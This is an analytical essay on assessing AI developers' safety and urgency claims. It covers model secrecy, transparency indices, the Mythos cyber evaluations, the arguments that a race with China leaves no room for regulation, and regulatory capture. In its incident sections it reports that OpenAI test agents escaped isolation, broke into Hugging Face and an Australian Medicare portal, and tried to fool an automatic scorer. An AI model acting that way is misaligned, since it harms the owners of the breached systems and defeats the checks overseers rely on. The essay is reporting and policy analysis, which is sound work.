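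Meanwhile, OpenAI and its partners looked for the harm it had predicted. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. But with the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it added that it could not be aware of every threat.

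OpenAI may have overestimated the danger, or misuse may have been rare because the best version was unavailable. The credibility scores support the first explanation, since the 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing and had been public for about three months. But three months is short, and successful deception is hard to spot. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Withholding the model could not have helped for long, because several outsiders reproduced OpenAI's work in whole or in part that same year, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

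Even if the fear was exaggerated, the episode doesn't look much like a pretext. OpenAI named the harm, looked for it, reported that it had found little, and ended the restriction within nine months.

### GPT-4 and what companies now keep back

OpenAI disclosed less four years later. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power used to train it and how the company assembled its training data. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

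Most of these details would help a competitor far more than a criminal, who could not afford to train such a model. One safety argument for withholding them is that publication would help careless developers catch up. But those developers are also competitors, so nobody can tell from the secrecy alone whether OpenAI was protecting the public or its business. Neither motive is a reason to withhold the details from a regulator who would keep them confidential.

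The training data may also be embarrassing, because authors and publishers can sue if they find their work in it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that developers became more secretive to gain a competitive advantage and to avoid liability. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but in March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four of the five summaries they reviewed earned a passing grade, and some of those came from small teams, so a large company can hardly claim that the work is too difficult.

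*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an index compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and who tested it, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. OpenAI's score had fallen by 14 points in a year and Anthropic's by 5.

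Some of the fall may be due to stricter scoring, since the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

The Index measures disclosure, so a company could score well while building a dangerous model. A company can also make up for silence about security incidents in its total score by disclosing its water use. Someone judging an urgency claim should therefore look at the few indicators that concern risk tests, outside evaluators and incidents. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of their risk tests, but seldom disclose enough about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests.

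### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

A government evaluator with access to the model can run its own tests. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as exceptionally good at finding software flaws that others had overlooked, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The company suggested that the model was too dangerous for public release, so it restricted access and set up Project Glasswing, an alliance with other technology companies, including competitors, to test cybersecurity.

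Critics can call such an announcement marketing by fear, because a company that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how capable its models are. Quinn, writing in Digit, called Mythos "much-hyped" and thought it was still unclear whether it posed the threat that Anthropic claimed. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, other people could test the warning's factual claim about what the model could do.

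The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, received early access to Mythos. It had been testing AI models' cyber skills since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, and could compare Mythos with its predecessors. Some of its tests are short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. On easier ones, it performed about as well as its competitors, as UC Today noted.

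The AI Security Institute's more demanding test, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. About a month later, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

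Ten attempts each is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded nine times in twenty between them, the newer one would still finish at least three successes ahead by chance about 18% of the time. Its success on the second simulation is better evidence that it had improved.

The tests confirmed that Mythos was more capable than earlier models and showed that it could take over a small, weakly defended network if someone gave it access and ordered it to attack. They did not show that it could defeat a good defence. As the institute itself stated, the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and Mythos was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

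It didn't judge Anthropic's motives or test whether restricting the model would prevent attacks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the original Mythos. So Anthropic's model was not the only dangerous one, and one company's restrictions would delay attacks only briefly unless its competitors also restricted their models.

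The institute published success rates and average numbers of steps but no instructions for an attack. Developers who say they must keep all such results secret to protect the public should explain why they could not do the same.

### Two incidents, by their dates

Three months after the Mythos tests, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) without the usual safeguards. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published its own account, so we don't have to rely on OpenAI to know that it happened. OpenAI (2026) concluded that capabilities which had been theoretical in laboratory tests "do apply in real-world settings".

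An incident also tests the developer's candour. Dates are a good first check because a company cannot easily reinterpret them later. In the table below, the Hugging Face dates are mostly OpenAI's own, as reported in Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) and Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The other column covers a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Most of its dates come from government emails that a minister tabled in parliament and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* put in order.

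| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI staff first see signs of trouble | Late May | By 12 August |
| OpenAI knows of the breach | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the owner | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it identified the agents as its own, and told the public the day after. But it was slow to respond to the first signs. One of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage of the message board set off a security alert on 5 July, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals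 a deeper problem*. OpenAI did not mention any of this in its 21 July announcement. It disclosed these signs in August and conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

The missed warnings were embarrassing, and the public heard about them last. OpenAI may simply have needed a few weeks to find them in its records, but its July announcement also gave critics grounds for suspicion. The title presented OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners addressing a security incident, and the text invited other defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

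### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study the agents' logs. They published their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. It corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. The reviewers explained to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. This is more worrying than stealing answers, because developers rely on automatic checks to supervise their agents.

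The reviewers were evidently free to contradict OpenAI, but it let them read the logs only in its offices, where they spent six days in all. OpenAI also limited the period they could study. Forlini gives it as 7 to 13 July, and Jackson and Ford as 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges exclude the signs in May and the aftermath. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said that the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging the incident's severity, and that the review arguably missed it.

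The six days were also too few. OpenAI eventually handed over more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the reviewers had to use AI models to read them, including one that had taken part in the breach. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found this automated analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, said that the team grasped some of the main facts only on its last day. The reviewers had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. METR acknowledged in a footnote to its report that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", which an inspector with legal powers would not need. Amodei proposed in September that evaluators be permanently embedded in the companies, which would at least give them more time.

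OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions its staff gave the agents, and the company did not answer Forlini's question about them. The instructions might help an attacker a little, reveal something about OpenAI's methods, or show that the staff had been careless. The reviewers or a regulator could have read them in private and said which of these applied.

### The Medicare portal

The agent had been told to research medical spending when it entered the Medicare portal on 18 June (early on the 19th in Canberra). It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The company says it learned of the breach only in August, while searching billions of old test and training runs. It did not notify Services Australia, the agency in charge, until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address for tips from the public.

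The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and confirmed the flaw and shut the portal on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not know about it for 55 of those days, which reflects badly on its monitoring but is not evidence about its honesty. The 29 days between its internal record and its email are harder to excuse, because the portal was still online and someone else could have exploited the flaw. A short private warning in August would have let the agency close the portal without drawing publicity to OpenAI. The company may have been checking its facts or working through a long list of other findings, but an inquiry could ask it to account for those 29 days.

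OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports. It shared responsibility for the last two weeks of silence with officials, who also had an interest in managing the news. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement".

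OpenAI told Hugging Face of its part in the breach on the day it found out, but waited four weeks to tell Services Australia about the much smaller Medicare breach. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and reported it to the authorities, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, while Services Australia had noticed nothing. OpenAI may disclose promptly only when somebody else is about to find out, or it may deal with its most serious incidents first. Two cases are too few to tell which. OpenAI has since reportedly promised to publish incidents within six business days once they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. That makes its disclosure times easier to compare, but outsiders should ask who decides when an incident is ready.

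A record of this kind can also mislead, because only companies that look for incidents will have one. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old logs. A developer that keeps poor logs or never searches them has nothing to disclose, so it will seem safer. Harsher public reactions to disclosures make companies more tempted not to search. Aviation authorities reduce a similar temptation by letting pilots report their mistakes in confidence, with some protection from penalties. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said he believed the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. He wants Congress to make reporting mandatory. Such a law would also need to require companies to keep their logs and search them.

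## Checking claims that a race leaves no room for regulation

A mandatory reporting law like the one Subramanyam wants will meet the objection that American developers are racing China and can't afford the delay. This urgency claim is easier to check than a warning about an unreleased model, because the laws that supposedly cause the delay are public, and so are many of the best Chinese models. But speakers often make the argument in a single sentence, and it depends on four premises:

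- There is a race, and the rival is close.
- Losing it would be very bad.
- The rule in question would slow the speaker's side materially.
- No other measure would protect the lead at less cost.

If any of these four claims is false, the exemption does not follow. Even if all four are true, the rule may still be worthwhile, because it may prevent something worse than a smaller lead. Officials usually argue at length that the race is real but say little about how many weeks of delay a particular rule would cause.

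### From antitrust to state AI laws

The AI Now Institute, Khlaaf's employer, traced the argument's history up to early 2023. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, in which he had written that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security risks of antitrust bills. Twelve former defence officials then signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

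In the institute's account, executives and defence officials first describe the rivalry as a race, and commissions then give that description official standing. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led a commission set up by Congress and then a privately funded successor with the same stated goals. Once people see AI companies as strategic national assets, exempting them from antitrust and privacy laws and giving them public money seems natural.

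The institute calls the antitrust version of the argument cynical. Its evidence shows who benefits and who has ties to whom, but does not prove cynicism. The institute makes a stronger case when it compares the lobbyists' claims about China with Chinese law. While the lobbyists warned that American rules would help an unregulated rival, the Chinese government was taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent and writing data protection rules.

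By 2025 companies were using the race argument against regulation of AI itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes their replies to the Trump administration's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state rules could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to become able to assess any powerful system quickly.

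In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Nearly every Republican senator voted for removal, so a senator could evidently worry about China and still reject the moratorium. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* counts at least two failed attempts at a moratorium in Congress before the president acted alone.

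He did so on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump declares that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or the states' own use of AI.

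Trump made three complaints about state laws: that they create fifty different regimes, that they force developers to build ideological bias into models, and that they regulate business outside the state. Only the complaint about fifty regimes has much to do with speed, and he did not estimate how long any state law delays developers. The complaint about bias would apply even if China had no AI industry, so the race was probably not his only reason for the order.

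Two months later, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

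On 20 March 2026, the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies could understand what frontier models can do. It also asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", a passage that the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* quotes with approval.

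Congress has passed no such law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

The November 2026 elections then gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill's preemption a floor, which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. The law firm WilmerHale considers broad preemption by Congress unlikely (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

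But Democrats can't write their own policy alone either. A bill has to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto and the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) adds that the executive order and its task force remain in place.

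As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly preempts state AI laws, but the administration still opposes them by other means. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

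### How close is China?

The competition is real. In 2018 Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy "the high ground" in AI, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology leading a new industrial revolution. Abiri quotes both speeches and accepts that AI raises real national security problems.

Measurements of the American lead vary. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which uses a site where people compare two models' answers. There, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Exam gaps can shrink just because both sides approach full marks, so a lead measured in time is more useful here. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4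 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier.

Outsiders can test Chinese models, unlike the Soviet launchers of the missile gap, so they can check the department's claim themselves. A listener can also compare a speaker's statements with each other. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, it has time for a short delay. An official who says a month of testing would lose the race must believe the lead is narrow.

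### What would losing mean?

Abiri calls the argument for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could, so a country should win the race before writing rules. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules cause serious delay, and winning the race makes the country safer on balance.

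He doubts that a lead can last, because AI spreads quickly. The price of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Developers released about two-thirds of 2023's foundation models openly, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. In 2024 the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment to China's $9.3 billion, yet the performance gap between the two countries narrowed. A country that waits for a secure lead before it regulates may therefore never regulate.

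An advocate of racing can reply that eight months could be enough, because a small lead might grow if the leader's AI helps to build the next one. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His evidence also supports both sides, since a lead that vanishes within months is less worth racing for but easier to lose through delay.

Abiri looks at three periods to decide whether winning the AI race makes a country safer. He expects cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation in the near term, then help with biological weapons, and finally systems that nobody controls. He argues that in each period, a country that drops its safeguards exposes itself at once, and its rivals soon obtain the same capabilities. That is a good argument against racing without safeguards, but it doesn't show that losing would be harmless. Americans would have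 reason to fear a Chinese government with much better cyberweapons, no matter how careful American companies had been.

"Losing" the race to China can mean selling fewer chatbots abroad, having weaker defences for a year, or falling permanently behind. Only the more serious losses could justify emergency measures, so anyone who warns of losing should say what China could do with its lead, and for how long.

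### Would the rule cause much delay?

Some of Abiri's evidence that good rules don't slow innovation is weaker than he suggests. He reports that the median time to review a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the regulator charge fees. This shows that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but a 9.9-month review would still use up an eight-month lead. He also cites a British scheme for testing financial products that cut authorisation time by 40%, but that is relative to the regulator's standard procedure, so it doesn't show how fast firms would move with no regulator. Abiri admits that bad rules can be costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis of 2008, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

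Abiri argues more convincingly against the idea that China races without rules. Since 2023, the Chinese government has required security assessments before developers offer generative AI to the public. Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval, though once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks. Abiri also reports that Beijing softened its first draft of the rules to help the industry, but American developers' Chinese competitors still can't release whatever they like.

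The better argument for preemption is that laws can be inconsistent. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says that laws may require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. States may also define AI products differently, and small firms might leave a state whose rules they can't afford to follow. These costs are real, but their size is uncertain. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the lobby group's own assumptions. He also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that count does not show how many of them conflict or how many would affect the training of a frontier model.

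A strict federal law would remove the inconsistencies between state laws just as well as a lenient one. The patchwork is therefore a reason for uniform rules, but not for few rules. Uniformity could also come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws on frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that agreement among several big states would "de facto create a national standard".

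About a year earlier, OpenAI had said that state rules could undermine national security. It may have found that this kind of law is only a small burden, or it may have accepted the best terms it could get. Axios favours the second explanation. Either way, OpenAI now apparently thinks it can keep up with China while obeying such a law.

Some conservatives reject preemption without a federal standard to replace the state laws. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against a three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said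 in December. This makes urgency an argument against a freeze, since it is risky to forbid lawmaking for three years if the technology moves too fast for ordinary lawmaking.

### A worked example

Suppose the American lead is eight months and would stay that long without a new law. Congress then requires an outside test before each release of a frontier model. The effect on the lead depends on how long the test takes and whether the developer can work on its next model during the test.

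| Rule | Lead after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports, no waiting | About 8 months | About 8 months |
| One-month test, other work continues | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month test, other work continues | 2 months | 2 months |
| One-month test, other work stops, three models a year | 5 months | China leads by 1 month |

A test delays each release by its own length, but the delays don't add up if other work continues during the test. If work stops, the developer loses three months every year, and its lead disappears after two years and eight months. A legislator worried about the race should therefore ask both how long a bill's tests take and whether development must stop during them.

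The eight-month estimate comes from one analysis of one Chinese model, and other tests might give a different figure. The one-month and six-month delays are loosely based on China's reviews, which cover political content as well as security and are a poor guide to an American test for dangerous capabilities. The calculation also counts only released models. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so delaying a release may not delay research by the same amount. If Chinese developers learn from American releases, a later release also slows them.

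The table's first row is closest to the laws now in dispute. California's law makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the Utah bill would have imposed similar duties. These duties take staff time, but they don't make a developer wait for approval. Someone who says that they would make a developer lose the race has to explain how the paperwork would delay the developer by months.

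Even a real delay may be worth accepting. If a one-month test lowered the chance of a catastrophic release from 2% to 1%, and losing the race would be as bad as the catastrophe, the test would be worthwhile unless the lost month raised the chance of losing by more than one percentage point. If losing would be a tenth as bad, that threshold would rise to ten points. Nobody knows the true numbers, but anyone who says there is no time for the test is assuming something about them.

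### Other ways to protect the lead

A government can also protect a lead by slowing the rival. The United States does this mainly through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has argued for stricter chip controls and better protection against theft of American technology. Abiri thinks chip controls have limited effect because Chinese developers stockpile chips and learn to use them more efficiently. But the controls don't require the United States to give up safety rules, so anyone who asks for an exemption from those rules should first explain why the controls wouldn't be enough.

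The Trump administration has been loosening export controls on AI chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both buyers as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of these chips in May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

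Trump announced the H200 policy on 8 December 2025, three days before he signed the order against state AI laws. He said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing, that the government would receive 25% of the proceeds, and that conditions would protect national security. The policy did not allow sales of Nvidia's newest chips. Officials had earlier defended selling a weaker chip, arguing that this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny customers to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

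This reasoning is coherent and may be right. If dependence on American chips holds back China's own industry, selling them could preserve the lead in the long run. The licences therefore don't prove that officials think the race is imaginary. They also don't show whether state laws slow developers, and they aren't evidence against a company like Anthropic, which wanted tighter controls.

But the licences do show that the administration will risk some of the lead for other benefits. America's advantage is largest in computing power, and the administration was willing to sell China more of it in return for revenue, jobs and the hope that China would come to depend on American technology. It can't then object to a safety law merely because the law might help China a little. It would have to argue that the law would reduce the lead more than the chip sales do, or bring less benefit.

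Critics of the licences should face the same check. A politician is being just as selective if he calls the race a myth when defending state laws and a grave danger when attacking Nvidia. Someone can consistently favour both chip controls and safety laws if he believes that the controls protect the lead and the laws barely reduce it. To compare the two policies, Congress could ask the Commerce Department to estimate how many months 880,000 chips would save Chinese developers and how many months California's law delays American ones.

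## Working out who gains from the remedy

Nvidia plainly gains from the chip licences, because it sells the chips. A developer's gain from a safety law is harder to see, because the law costs every developer something. But a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more or keeps new ones out. Economists explained how this happens long before anyone proposed regulating AI.

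### Three mechanisms

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which supposedly protected the country's supply in case of war. The limit cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry just as much. Stigler argued that the industry preferred the limit because a subsidy attracts new firms, which claim a share of it, while existing refiners could keep the import quotas to themselves.

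He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. An industry may also use rules against a substitute for its product. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

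Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", and an anniversary essay in ProMarket says he "overclaims". Stigler also described how regulation can help small firms, which often have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%.

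The economist Sam Peltzman took a milder view than Stigler. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he thought a rule could improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. An established drug company can afford to prove a new medicine safe much more easily than a small innovator can, but patients still benefit from the proof.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how such rules win political support. When he reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly ones. He compared them to the bootleggers who supported laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted their legal competitors shut for the day. The two groups did not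 need to meet or agree about anything else.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that is sceptical of AI regulation, casts safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers. It says such alliances "need not be cynical", because people in an industry may share the campaigners' concerns. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule that it also profits from. The theory applies just as well to R Street's own preference for having private bodies, such as insurers and industry associations, govern AI. Libertarians can support that on principle while developers support it because it is cheap.

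The third mechanism comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). A company that sells below cost to drive out a competitor loses money immediately and may never recover it. It may do better to raise the competitor's costs, for instance by supporting a regulation that it can itself obey at little expense. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) adds that this can work even if the competitor stays in the market. A competitor with higher costs will tend to sell less or charge more, and either helps the company that supported the regulation. The company gains overall if the extra sales or higher prices are worth more to it than its own cost of compliance.

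### One compliance cost, two firms

Suppose a safety law costs every developer, whatever its size, $10 million a year for staff, tests and reports. One firm has $50 million in revenue and another has $50 billion, and each would otherwise make a 10% profit on its revenue. The law costs the small firm 20% of its revenue and turns a $5 million profit into a $5 million loss. It costs the large firm 0.02%, leaving a profit of $4.99 billion.

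The burden is a thousand times heavier for the small firm, but the large one does not necessarily gain. At the same profit margin, the large firm needs $100 million in extra sales to earn back its $10 million. If the small firm closed and all its customers moved to the large one, they would add only $50 million in sales. The large firm would gain overall if the law removed more than two such firms, or if weaker competition let it raise its prices by just over 0.02%. It would also gain if the law stopped a small firm that was about to become a serious competitor. Small AI firms can become serious competitors quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026, to $65 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

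Now suppose that the law applies only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |
| $499 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The small firm now pays nothing, so the large one gains no advantage over it. The disadvantage moves to medium-sized firms. A firm whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million loses about a fifth of its profit, and its revenue has to reach about $600 million before it makes as much profit as it did just below the threshold. A firm with $5 billion in revenue still pays ten times as large a share of it as a firm with $50 billion.

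Real compliance costs are only partly fixed. A company with many models has more tests to run and more incidents to report, which narrows the difference between large and small firms. If a rule also delays each release by a month, the large firm loses more sales, but a start-up with one product and little cash may go bankrupt while it waits.

### Size thresholds in state laws

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature first passed a bill covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, but later amendments replaced this threshold with California's revenue figure. Anyone assessing the Illinois law's effect on competition should likewise ask how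 much computing and how much revenue bring a developer under its main duties.

The choice of measure affects safety as well as competition. A revenue threshold exempts a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing, even if its model is the most dangerous in the world. A threshold based on computing or training costs would cover that laboratory, but could also cover a small firm that spends most of its money on one ambitious model. California's combination is a compromise, because the laboratory without revenue still has some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

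### Altman's licences

A licensing requirement is a much higher barrier than a reporting requirement, because a firm without a licence is not allowed to compete at all. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licences and tests for AI models above a certain level of capability. According to a New York Times summary quoted by Econlib, a website that favours free markets, he wanted safety tests that models must pass before release and an agency to license the development of large models.

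The senators gave Altman a friendly hearing, but Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro were hostile in their Econlib article. They argued that the cost of computing and talent already made the market hard to enter and that regulatory capture would make entry "virtually impossible". In their view, OpenAI hoped to protect its profits by keeping competitors out instead of constantly improving ChatGPT. They also complained that Altman's warnings were too vague to justify the remedy.

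Licences fit Stigler's theory better than most AI proposals do. But Crombie and Nicastro infer OpenAI's motive mainly from its pursuit of profit, which does not show whether OpenAI would have wanted licences without the commercial advantage. A government that believed the warnings might well want licences too, just as governments license nuclear reactors. The capability threshold also complicates the charge, because OpenAI, as the leading developer, would probably have been among the first to need a licence. In any case, Congress never created the agency.

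### Sacks and Anthropic

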